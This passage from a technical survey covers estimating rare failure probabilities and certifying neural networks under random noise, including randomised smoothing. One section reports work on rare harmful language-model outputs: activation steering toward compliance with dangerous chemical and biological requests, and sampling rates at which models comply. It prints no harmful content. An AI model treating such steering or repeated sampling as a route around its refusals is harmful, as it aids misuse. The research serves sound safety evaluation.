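The small steps in the algorithm must preserve the noise distribution, or the shares will be wrong. For Gaussian noise, each step can replace $\delta$ with $(\delta + a\,\eta)/\sqrt{1+a^2}$, where $\eta$ is a fresh draw of the same noise and $a$ sets the step size. The result has the same distribution as $\delta$. This procedure needs no maximum radius, so splitting works for unbounded noise, although Webb and colleagues tested it on uniform noise.

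Their first test used a small network that predicts from six inputs whether two cars will collide. It came with 500 properties to check, and formal verification had shown that 172 of them could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172 and estimated a probability of zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with ten billion draws missed the eight rarest violations and took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for a typical splitting run.

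For image classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the splitting estimates agreed closely with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to sample. The smallest estimates remain unchecked because plain sampling could not measure them. CIFAR-10 needed more steps per copy than MNIST, which has about a quarter as many input dimensions.

When no failure exists, the algorithm would keep raising its thresholds forever. Its running estimate can only fall, so it stops and returns zero once the estimate drops below a preset minimum. With a minimum of about $10^{-109}$, Webb and colleagues could follow changes that plain sampling would never detect. They tracked a digit classifier as it was trained to resist perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, and found that its robustness to random perturbations of up to 0.3 began to decline after about 20 rounds.

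### Replacing one perturbation at a time

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, discard only the lowest-scoring of $N$ perturbations at each stage and replace it with a moved copy of another. Each replacement multiplies the remaining probability by about $1 - 1/N$, so a failure of probability $p$ appears after roughly $N \ln(1/p)$ replacements. The number of replacements therefore grows with the logarithm of $1/p$, whereas the number of samples needed in plain sampling grows with $1/p$.

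They use the method as a test. The evaluator sets a limit on the failure probability, and the network passes if no failure appears within a fixed number of replacements. With only two perturbations at a time and a limit of $10^{-10}$, 64 replacements are enough to ensure that a network above the limit has at most a 1% chance of passing. But the test also rejects many networks that are below the limit. By their formula, a network's failure probability has to be almost 7,000 times smaller than the limit for the network to pass half the time. With 20 perturbations and 512 replacements, it has to be only 13 times smaller.

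The guarantee holds exactly only if each replacement is as good as an independent draw above the threshold, which a finite number of steps can't ensure. Tit and colleagues compared their test with a formal verifier on ACAS Xu, a set of networks that steer unmanned aircraft away from collisions. Their test passed all 107 cases that the verifier had proved safe, but also nine that it had not certified. They attribute these false positives to the limit of $10^{-50}$ not being low enough. That seems doubtful, because the networks have five inputs, so a region of that probability would span about a ten-billionth of each input's range. It is at least as likely that the test missed larger regions because it used two perturbations and 40 steps per replacement.

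### Following the gradient

Random steps rarely lead toward an error in thousands of dimensions. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) uses the network's gradient to guide the steps. It replaces the hard thresholds with a weight $e^{-\beta V(\delta)}$, where $V$ is the lead of the original label over the runner-up, or zero if the label has changed. At $\beta = 0$, every perturbation has a weight of 1. As $\beta$ grows, the weights of perturbations that cause no error shrink to zero, so the average weight under the noise falls from 1 to $p$. The algorithm raises $\beta$ in stages, estimates the ratio of average weights between successive stages, and multiplies these ratios, much as path sampling does for the $q$-norm.

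They first tested it on the running example, a linear classifier under Gaussian noise. At $p = 10^{-6}$ the gradient helped only moderately, but at $10^{-12}$ it clearly reduced the error for the same amount of computation. On an MNIST image with a failure probability of about $2.7 \times 10^{-16}$, ordinary splitting needed at least 500 steps per copy to come close to that value, while guided splitting needed only ten.

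Splitting underestimates the risk when it uses too few steps. For one ImageNet picture, the gradient-guided methods estimated ResNet-18's failure probability at $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$, while ordinary splitting returned zero even at the settings that used the most computation. Even an estimator that is correct on average can be too low on most runs and very high on a few, so an evaluator who runs it once will probably underestimate the risk.

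### Shifting the noise toward the boundary

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution in which failures are common, then weights each failure by how much less likely it is under the real noise. For the linear classifier, one can keep the Gaussian's width but centre it on the boundary, at $-m\,w$. Let $t = -w^\top\delta$ be the push toward the boundary. The ratio of the original density to the shifted one depends only on $t$, and the estimate is

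$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[t_i \ge m]\,\exp\!\left(\frac{m^2 - 2m\,t_i}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

About half of the draws now fail. With $m = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, a failure exactly on the boundary has a weight of $e^{-12.5} = 3.7 \times 10^{-6}$, and failures beyond it have smaller weights. The average is $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, and about 570 draws are enough for a precision of 10%.

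The table shows how many classifier evaluations each method needs for that precision, for the running example and for a classifier with a margin of 0.70. It assumes 1,000 steps per copy for splitting and 40 for single replacement, as in the ACAS Xu and collision tests. It also assumes that these steps make the copies practically independent.

| Method | $p = 2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $p = 10^{-12}$ |
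|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 350 million | 100 trillion |
| Splitting, 10% survive | 40 million | 130 million |
| Replacing one at a time | 0.9 million | 3.1 million |
| Gaussian shifted to the boundary | 570 | 810 |

The shifted Gaussian works so well because we know where the boundary is. For a neural network, the evaluator has to find the errors first, for example with an attack. Webb and colleagues avoided importance sampling because it scales poorly with dimension. In this example, if the evaluator also makes the sampling noise 10% wider in all 3,072 dimensions, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of about $10^{20}$. Almost every draw then has a negligible weight, and the average depends mostly on a few draws that almost never occur.

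### Extrapolating from the worst draws

Extreme value theory tries to do without any observed failures. The evaluator records a score on ordinary draws, fits a curve to the highest scores, and extends it to the level at which the model fails. For a wide class of distributions, once a score $Z$ has passed a high threshold $u$, the chance that it goes at least $v$ further is approximately

$$\Pr(Z > u + v \mid Z > u) \approx \Big(1 + \frac{\xi v}{b}\Big)^{-1/\xi},$$

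where $b$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape. The three kinds of tail described earlier for sampled maxima correspond to a negative $\xi$ (a hard upper limit), a positive $\xi$ (a power law) and $\xi = 0$ (Gaussian tails, for which the formula becomes $e^{-v/b}$). Some distributions fit none of these shapes. A tail that falls like $1/\ln x$ is too heavy, and one that keeps alternating between steep and flat stretches never settles.

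Even when the shape is right, the data may not reach far enough into the tail. Suppose an evaluator of the linear classifier has enough data to make sampling error negligible, and fits $e^{-v/b}$ to the pushes in the worst 1% of draws. Extending the curve to five standard deviations gives a failure probability of $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$, 13 times too high. Fitting only the worst 0.01% gives $4.8 \times 10^{-7}$, less than twice the true value. The method overestimates the risk here because a Gaussian tail keeps getting steeper. With a power-law tail, it would eventually underestimate the risk.

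No fit can detect a change that begins beyond the range of the data. Suppose that one draw in 100 million comes from a sensor glitch with ten times the usual standard deviation. A million draws have only a 1% chance of including a glitch, so the data will probably look Gaussian. Yet for a classifier with a margin of 0.7, the glitches raise the failure probability by a factor of nearly 2,000, from $1.3 \times 10^{-12}$ to $2.4 \times 10^{-9}$. The classifier's behavior can also change beyond the data. The right label's lead might shrink steadily over all the observed noise and then level off just above zero, in which case the predicted failures would never happen.

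### Rare outputs of language models

Language models pose a similar problem, since a response that appears once in a million queries may never show up in testing. Wu and Hilton (2024) compared estimators on three small transformers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They built inputs by drawing each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from one of eight distributions, such as Spanish text or Python code. The task was to estimate how often the model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens whose probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion samples, were between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and allowed each estimator only 65,536 calls to the model.

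Two methods used gradients to steer importance sampling toward inputs that favour the target token. Two others used the model's internal values without searching for such inputs. The better of these splits the final activations into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by splitting the activations. Fitting a Gaussian to the gap between the target token's score and the leading token's score was barely better than always guessing the same number. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted their outputs using tokens whose true probabilities were known. An evaluator facing an unknown risk usually can't do this, so the results are somewhat optimistic.

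Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search, because a search can be infeasible even when the probability is easy to estimate. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Nobody can practically find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the output as random immediately gives the probability of that chosen output.

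Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead. A language model usually picks its words at random, so each query has its own probability $q$ of producing a harmful answer. They estimate the level that $q$ exceeds on only one query in $n$, which is the quantile from the earlier section with $\rho = 1/n$. They convert each probability to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln q)$ and assume that, far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above $\psi$ is linear in $\psi$. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extend it.

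They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. The straight line's forecasts of the highest $q$ were off by a factor of 50 on average (averaged on a log scale), compared with 250 for a log-normal curve fitted to all the scores. The difference was much larger when they forecast how many queries would exceed a given probability of producing a telling keyword. The straight line was then off by a factor of six or seven, and the log-normal curve by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. Most queries are harmless, so a curve fitted to all of them mainly describes the harmless ones.

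Jones and colleagues warn that the test set may not reach the true tail and that a fit to ten points is sensitive to chance. They also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which would not hold if an attacker adapted to the model.

Their method needs $q$ for each test query, and measuring it by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute needed with importance sampling. They add a vector to the model's internal activations that makes it more likely to comply with harmful requests, sample answers from this altered model, and reweight them by their probability under the original. The ideal sampling distribution would produce only harmful answers, in proportion to their original probabilities, but constructing it requires already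 knowing $q$. They instead search for the strength of the alteration that comes closest to this ideal. They also blend in the original model, so that every answer it can give remains possible.

Repeated sampling showed why small failure probabilities need to be estimated. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word. With 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Importance sampling produced estimates that matched those from plain sampling, using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

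Rephrasing a request could greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful answer. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from $5 \times 10^{-12}$ to 0.0015 when another model rephrased it. The smaller figure is far too small to confirm with 10,000 plain samples. It also relies on an automated judge to recognise harmful answers. If the judge wrongly flags even one harmless answer in a million, these false flags will far outnumber the harmful answers. Angell and colleagues also used their estimates for 30% of about 7,700 rephrased requests to predict the highest risk among the rest, and the predictions were close. They describe parallel work by Dorman and colleagues (2026), who sampled rare outputs with a Markov chain instead of an altered model, but tested the method on the readability of children's stories.

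### Missed regions and the assumed noise

Any of these methods can prove that failures exist by finding one, but an estimate of zero does not prove that there are none. Suppose the linear classifier had a second region of errors on the opposite side, at a distance of 0.4. The true failure probability would be $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$. Noise shifted toward the first boundary reaches the second region only about once in $10^{19}$ draws, so the estimate would stay near $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, more than 100 times too low, with an apparent precision of 10%. Adding draws shifted toward the second region would correct the estimate, but the evaluator would have to know about that region.

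Splitting can miss a failure region when the score does not indicate that the region is near. If the right label keeps a large lead until just before the second boundary, the first few thresholds discard nearly all perturbations on that side, and every later copy descends from perturbations on the other side. Repeating the run may not reveal the problem. On ACAS Xu, ten runs of single replacement made the same decisions, including the nine false positives.

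A more precise estimate also doesn't correct a wrong noise model, and Wang and colleagues warn that an inappropriate distribution can understate the risk. Suppose the classifier in the running example has equal weights, and flickering light adds the same Gaussian amount to every pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The flicker is a hundredth of the noise already in each pixel and raises the pixel's standard deviation by only 0.005%, so measurements of single pixels would not reveal it. But its effects on the pixels add up, as with the correlated noise earlier, and the failure probability rises from $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ to $6.1 \times 10^{-6}$, a factor of 21. An engineer could detect the flicker by measuring the average brightness of whole frames, which varies 14% more than it would with independent noise.

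## Certificates for random noise and certificates made with it

An estimate of a small failure probability can be far too low with nothing to reveal the error. A certificate is a proved bound, so it avoids this problem as long as its assumptions hold. Two kinds of certificate involve random noise, and they are easy to confuse. One bounds the failure probability $p$ under a stated noise distribution. The other comes from randomised smoothing, where the defender adds noise to the input to prove that no perturbation up to a certain length changes the label. Zhao points out that smoothing aims to certify a safe radius, so drawing random perturbations does not in itself make it a way of studying probabilistic robustness.

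Neither guarantee implies the other. As shown earlier, a model with no errors near the input can still fail on almost every noisy draw. A model that fails on only three draws in ten million could still make an error 0.001 away from the input.

### Turning linear bounds into probabilities

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, start from tools that verify networks against the worst case. Let $g(x)$ be the lead of the predicted class over one other class. For every input within a ball around the clean image $x_0$, these tools can enclose $g$ between two linear functions:

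$$a_L^\top x + b_L \;\le\; g(x) \;\le\; a_U^\top x + b_U.$$

A worst-case verifier finds the lowest value of the lower function in the ball. PROVEN instead calculates how often the lower function is zero or negative when $x$ is random. Let $\mu_L = a_L^\top x_0 + b_L$ be its value at the clean image. Under Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per entry, the lower function is a sum of Gaussian terms, so if the linear bound holds on every draw,

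$$\Pr\big(g(x_0+\delta) \le 0\big) \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu_L}{\sigma\,\|a_L\|}\right).$$

With more than two classes, adding these bounds over all wrong classes gives a bound on $p$. For the linear classifier in the running example, the lower function is the score itself and $\mu_L$ is 0.5, so the formula gives the exact value, $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$.

For symmetric, independent noise of at most $r$ per pixel, PROVEN uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the probability of failure by $e^{-\mu_L^2/(2r^2\|a_L\|^2)}$. This can allow much more noise than a worst-case certificate does. If the linear classifier has equal weights, a worst-case verifier can certify its label only up to $r = 0.009$. Accepting failure on 0.01% of draws raises the limit to 0.116, because random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out.

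Weng and colleagues found much smaller gains for neural networks. The table shows the largest $r$ they could certify with their better bounding technique:

| Network | Worst case | 99.99% of noise | Gain | 5% of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 neurons | 0.02746 | 0.04912 | 78.9% | 0.05307 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.03158 | 0.05560 | 76.1% | 0.05818 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 33.9% | 0.01295 |
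| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 15.8% | 0.00265 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 10.6% | 0.00210 |

The last column shows that, for the deeper networks, accepting failure on 95% of draws instead of 0.01% raises the limit by less than 1%. The method is limited by its linear bounds, which get looser as the ball grows. In deep networks, they become useless soon after the worst-case limit, however lenient the tolerance. With an older bounding technique, the gain for both CIFAR-10 networks was only 1.6%.

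These figures are for bounded noise. Gaussian noise can fall outside the ball, where the linear bounds can fail. For example, if a ReLU unit's input $z$ stays between −1 and 1 for every image in the ball, the line $(z+1)/2$ is a valid upper bound on the unit's output over that range. At $z = 2$, however, the line gives 1.5 and the unit outputs 2.

Weng and colleagues deal with this by limiting the standard deviation to a third of the ball's radius, so that 99.7% of the noise lies inside. But a set that misses 0.3% of the noise can't support a guarantee for 99.99% of draws. The 99.7% also applies to each pixel separately. If the noise is independent across pixels, all 784 pixels of an MNIST image stay within three standard deviations on only 12% of draws. A limit of 5.4 standard deviations would miss only about one draw in 19,000, and the evaluator could add that share to the bound on $p$.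 But for the same ball, the standard deviation could then be only a little over half as large.

### Bounding the slope instead of the loss

A different bound holds for Gaussian noise without any ball. It uses the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the score, the most that the score can change per unit of change in the input. (In this section, $L$ is this constant and not the loss.)

Let $M > 0$ be the median score over noisy copies of the input. At least half of the copies have a score of $M$ or more, and any input closer than $M/L$ to one of these must have a positive score. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the noise lands within that distance with probability at least $\Phi(M/L\sigma)$. Therefore

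$$p \le \Phi\!\left(-\frac{M}{L\sigma}\right).$$

A better-known version uses the mean score. The probability that the score falls $t$ or more below its mean is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2}{2L^2\sigma^2}\right).$$

In the running example, $L = 1$ because the weight vector has length 1. The median and the mean are both 0.5. The median version gives the exact failure probability. The mean version gives $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$, the same as the earlier bound for noise with independent entries.

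The Lipschitz constant is a worst case over the whole space, but unlike the worst-case loss, it remains informative under unbounded noise. The nearly flat linear predictor and the steep one had the same infinite worst-case error under Gaussian noise, yet their Lipschitz constants are 0.001 and 1,000. Limiting the slope limits how fast the loss can grow with distance, and Gaussian noise rarely moves an input far in any direction that matters to the loss. Multiplying all the network's outputs by ten also multiplies $M$, $t$ and $L$ by ten, so the bounds stay the same, although the average cross-entropy could change greatly.

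The mean must be the mean score over noisy copies, not the score of the clean image. The two can differ by as much as $L\sigma\sqrt{d}$, or 5.54 in the running example, but sampling can estimate the mean with little compute. With 1,000 draws and 99.9% confidence, the true mean is at most 0.012 below the sample mean. If the sample mean is 0.5, this proves that $p$ is below $7 \times 10^{-6}$. Without the Lipschitz constant, 1,000 draws with no failures would prove only that $p$ is below $7 \times 10^{-3}$.

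A good value of $L$ is hard to find for a neural network. One way to bound it is to multiply together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change in its input, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that such bounds tend to be very loose for expressive networks. If the bound for each of ten layers is 1.5 times too high, the resulting value of $L$ is 58 times too high. In the running example, that would weaken the bound from $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$ to 0.996.

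The bound also depends on the Gaussian tail. Under the Student's t noise used earlier, the linear classifier has the same Lipschitz constant but fails once in 620 draws.

### Certificates from samples

Plain sampling can certify any model under any noise that an evaluator can draw from, but only with some statistical confidence. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, call such methods "probably sound", as opposed to sound methods, whose bounds are certain. In a statement such as "$p$ is below one in a million with 99.9% confidence", one in a million is the limit on how often the noise causes an error, and 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky sample produces a false bound.

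Several methods in Zhao's overview use Hoeffding's inequality or variants of it. When failures are rare, the choice of inequality greatly affects how many draws are needed. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an estimate within 0.1 percentage points of the truth, with 99.99% confidence, after about 5 million draws. Reducing the error to at most one in a million would take about 5 trillion draws. The exact binomial calculation needs only 9.2 million draws without a failure to prove that $p$ is below one in a million with the same confidence. Hoeffding's inequality needs more draws because its bound doesn't depend on the variance of the failure count, which is very small when failures are rare.

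### Dividing up the input space

Boetius and colleagues avoid sampling with branch and bound, a method that splits a hard problem into smaller ones until each is easy to decide. Applied to random noise, it works roughly as follows:

1. Start with a box that contains the possible inputs.
2. Use worst-case verification to check whether the model is right everywhere in the box or wrong everywhere in it.
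3. If neither can be proved, split the box and check the parts.
4. Add up the probabilities of the boxes where the model is always right. This is a lower bound on the chance of a correct output.
5. Subtract the total probability of the boxes where it is always wrong from 1. This is an upper bound.

The algorithm took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier one, on a robustness problem for ACAS Xu, the aircraft networks with five inputs. The general problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check, so no algorithm is likely to be fast on every network.

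Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, apply the idea to Gaussian noise. They start with a box that holds more than 99.999% of the noise and count everything outside it as undecided. The final interval is therefore valid for the full Gaussian distribution, and leaving that region undecided widens it by at most 0.001 percentage points. Truncating the noise would be worse because the result would apply to a different distribution. To place the splits well, they sample points near the boundary between right and wrong outputs and fit a regression tree, a model that divides the space with a series of simple cuts.

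Their intervals for the probability of a safe output were between 1.5 and 7.6 percentage points wide on nine ACAS Xu networks, and took 47 to 386 seconds of parallel computation. A simpler method that halves each box along its longest side timed out after two hours on all nine. The narrowest interval, 98.5% to 100%, is still far too wide to prove a failure rate below one in a million. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, between 8% and 65% of the probability remained undecided. In 3,072 dimensions, halving every side once would produce more than $10^{924}$ boxes.

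Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, split on neurons instead of inputs. A ReLU unit is linear on each side of zero, so considering the two cases separately removes one source of error from the linear bounds. Once every relevant neuron has a fixed sign, the network is linear and the bounds are exact. The task was to decide within two minutes whether a network keeps its label on at least 95% of draws. For a CIFAR-10 network with ten layers of 1,024 neurons, the better of their two versions decided every case, compared with 50% for PROVEN and 43% for the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues. On ACAS Xu, where the networks have only five inputs, splitting the input space decided 92% of cases, compared with 48% for splitting on neurons.

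All three methods assume bounded inputs, so in a test on small networks Wang and Tsiotras truncated the Gaussian to a ball containing 99.7% of its probability. Proving that the label holds on 95.3% of the truncated noise would guarantee 95% under the original noise. The correction is small here, but it would rule out any tolerance below 0.3%. Wang and Tsiotras also estimated the probabilities of the separate cases by sampling, so in practice their certificates hold with high confidence, usually above 99.99%, rather than with certainty.

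### Adding noise as a defence

Randomised smoothing turns any base classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier, which returns the label that $f$ gives most often to noisy copies of the input. The defender generates the noise and so knows its distribution, while the attacker can choose any perturbation up to some length.

Cohen and colleagues proved how long that perturbation can be before it changes the majority vote. Suppose there are two classes, and $f$ returns class A on a share $p_A > 1/2$ of the noisy copies of $x$. The attacker moves $x$ by a vector $v$ of length $r$.

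1. The defender knows only the share $p_A$, so the proof has to cover the worst $f$ with that share: the one that returns A least often on noisy copies of $x+v$.
2. Take a noisy copy $x+z$. The density of the noise around $x+v$ at this point, divided by the density around $x$, is $e^{(2v^\top z - r^2)/2\sigma^2}$. This ratio depends only on how far $z$ extends in the direction of $v$.
3. The worst $f$ returns A where the ratio is smallest. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, this region is a half-space, containing all points that extend at most $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ in the direction of $v$.
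4. The noisy copies of $x+v$ lie a distance $r$ farther in that direction, so the share labelled A falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$.
5. This share stays above one half as long as $r$ is less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

No attacker can change the smoothed label with a perturbation shorter than $R$. For several classes, the radius is $\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$, where $p_B$ is the share of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius is possible without knowing more about $f$.

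The two-class radius has the same formula as the distance to a flat boundary, so in the running example it is exactly 0.5. Smoothing a linear classifier doesn't change any of its labels, so here the certificate is valid for the base classifier too.

For a curved boundary, the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. In the earlier example where a sphere of radius 100 encloses the errors, the base classifier's nearest error is 0.5 away, but the failure probability is $3 \times 10^{-11}$, which gives a certified radius of 0.65. The certified radius can exceed 0.5 because smoothing moves the boundary about 0.15 farther from the input. Someone who certified the smoothed classifier and then deployed the base classifier to save time would lose the guarantee.

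Smoothing also avoids the problem of finding a Lipschitz constant. Cohen and colleagues mention a later result that the function $\Phi^{-1}(p_A(x))$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$, where $p_A(x)$ is the share of noisy copies of $x$ that the base classifier $f$ assigns to class A. This holds for any $f$, however steep or irregular, so nobody has to analyse its layers.

This allowed Cohen and colleagues to certify large networks. They trained ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet pictures, because a network that has seen only clean pictures may not recognise noisy ones, and certified 500 test images:

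| Radius | Best $\sigma$ | Correct and certified | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

A perturbation of length 1 could change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each on the 0–255 scale. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) improved these results by combining smoothing with adversarial training.

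### How sampling caps the radius

For a neural network, the share $p_A$ is unknown, so the defender has to estimate a lower bound on it from samples. Suppose all $n$ noisy copies get label A. With confidence $1-\alpha$, the most one can conclude is that $p_A \ge \alpha^{1/n}$, and the largest radius that the defender can certify is

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

With 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, $\alpha^{1/n}$ is 0.999931 and the cap is $3.8\,\sigma$. Using ten times as many copies raises the cap only to about $4.35\,\sigma$. Even a classifier that returned A for every possible input would get no larger certificate, although no perturbation could change its output.

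For the running example at $\sigma = 0.1$, the certified distance is capped at 0.38 with 100,000 copies, below the true distance of 0.5. At $\sigma = 0.25$, errors are common enough to appear among the copies, and the same number would typically give a certified distance of about 0.49. Raising the noise level therefore works better than drawing more copies, as long as the base classifier can still recognise the noisier images.

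The confidence level applies to each image separately, so a defender who certifies 10,000 images at 99.9% confidence should expect up to ten false certificates. Certification also takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. Predicting a label without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, which is still too slow for a camera that takes 30 images a second.

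When the vote is close, their procedure abstains. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by moving an image to where the vote is nearly tied, which may be possible even within the certified radius.

### Why unbounded noise helps

The Gaussian's unbounded support, which made the worst case meaningless, is an advantage for smoothing. Moving a Gaussian's centre doesn't change which sets have probability zero, so if the base classifier returns A with probability 1 under noise centred at $x$, it also does so under noise centred at any other point. The certified radius therefore grows without limit as $p_A$ approaches 1.

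With bounded noise, a large enough shift separates the two noise distributions completely, so a base classifier could be right on every noisy copy of $x$ and wrong on every noisy copy of $x+v$. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for uniform noise on any set $S$. If the base classifier errs with probability $p$ around $x$, then after a shift by $v$ its error probability can rise to $p$ plus the share of the shifted set that lies outside $S$. The certificate fails once this total reaches one half, which happens long before the two sets separate.

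The table applies this to three kinds of noise, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 per entry in 3,072 dimensions. It assumes the base classifier is known to be right on every draw.

| Smoothing noise | Largest certified Euclidean radius |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | unlimited |
| Uniform in a ball | 0.13 |
| Uniform in a cube | 0.0043 |

The cube does so badly because an attacker can shift every pixel slightly. Each shift removes a small fraction of the overlap, and these losses compound over 3,072 pixels.

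In experiments on CIFAR-10, uniform noise in a ball and other spherical distributions performed about as well as Gaussian noise against attacks of limited Euclidean norm, though none did better. Yang and colleagues used the best noise level for each radius, which helps explain the similar results. If the base classifier errs on 10% of draws, the certified radius is $1.28\,\sigma$ for Gaussian noise and $1.05\,\sigma$ for uniform noise in a ball, so a moderately higher $\sigma$ for the uniform noise makes up the difference.

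Noise with bounded support is sometimes the better choice. Yang and colleagues found that uniform noise in a cube was the most effective defence against attackers with a limit on the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels (the $\ell_1$ norm). At a radius of 4, it certified 18% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 3% for Laplace noise, the previous best method, which has unbounded support. Their theory explains this by the shape of the noise. For inputs where the vote is nearly tied, the best noise has the same density everywhere on the surface of a sphere for a Euclidean limit, or of a cube for an $\ell_1$ limit.

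*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) uses discrete noise to derive guarantees against attackers who may change only a certain number of pixels, but by any amount. It also shows that knowing the base classifier's structure, for example that it is a decision tree, can make the certificate larger.

### Limits per pixel and the cost of certificates

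Smoothing works poorly against the most common threat model, a limit on the change to each pixel. A Euclidean radius $R$ guarantees only that the label stays the same if every pixel changes by up to $R/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10 images, a radius of 0.5 covers changes of about two steps on the 0–255 scale, far short of the usual limit of 8.

Yang and colleagues proved that no noise distribution can certify useful accuracy for per-pixel limits much larger than $1/\sqrt{d}$ if the certificate uses only the probability of the correct label. The noise has to be strong enough to hide the attacker's changes, but in high dimension noise that strong also hides the differences the classifier needs to tell images apart. The theorem doesn't cover methods that collect more information about the base classifier, though an earlier method that did this needed about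 100 times as much computation. It also doesn't cover methods that replace added noise with a different kind of randomness, such as showing the classifier a random subset of the pixels. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes asymmetric smoothing, which certifies regions that extend farther in some directions than in others.

Researchers still use Cohen and colleagues' Gaussian certificate in 2026, and much of the new work tries to reduce the computation that certification requires. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aims to speed up certification. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes proxy certificates that take less computation and have marginal guarantees, which usually means the guarantees hold on average over the data and not for each input.

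Using fewer samples also reduces computation, but it lowers the largest radius that can be certified. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies a detector of network attacks with 200 noisy copies per input, which limits the certified radius to $1.8\,\sigma$ at 99.9% confidence. In its tests, the share of inputs that withstood actual attacks exceeded the certified share by up to 30 percentage points, which the paper attributes to the small number of copies. Part of the gap probably has other causes. The attacks were designed against a different model, so stronger ones might have succeeded more often, and the share that withstood them counted only inputs that the detector had classified correctly before the attack.

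## Letting an adversary choose the noise distribution

Every failure probability and every certificate for random noise assumes a noise distribution, and engineers rarely know that distribution exactly. They can instead describe a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions that they consider possible and report the worst expected loss over the set:

$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim Q}\big[\ell\big(h(x+\delta),\, y\big)\big].$$

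A distributional threat model is a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of noise distributions, usually those near some reference distribution. The adversary picks one, and the perturbation is drawn from it at random. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the Gaussian, the criterion is the average loss under Gaussian noise. If it contains every distribution, the adversary can put all the probability on one perturbation that fools the classifier, so the worst-case loss is again 1 for every useful classifier.

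### Limiting the average size

A simple set of distributions that works on unbounded space limits the mean square of the perturbation by requiring $\mathbb{E}\|\delta\|^2 \le \varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square budget throughout this section. Perturbations can be any length, but long ones must be rare. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the adversary can use perturbations of length 10 on at most one draw in 10,000, and perturbations of length 1,000 on at most one in 100 million.

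In the running example, the shortest perturbation that fools the linear classifier has length 0.5, so its squared length is 0.25. The adversary can afford it on a share $\varepsilon^2/0.25$ of draws and leaves the input alone on the rest. The worst failure probability is therefore

$$\min\!\big(1,\ (\varepsilon/0.5)^2\big),$$

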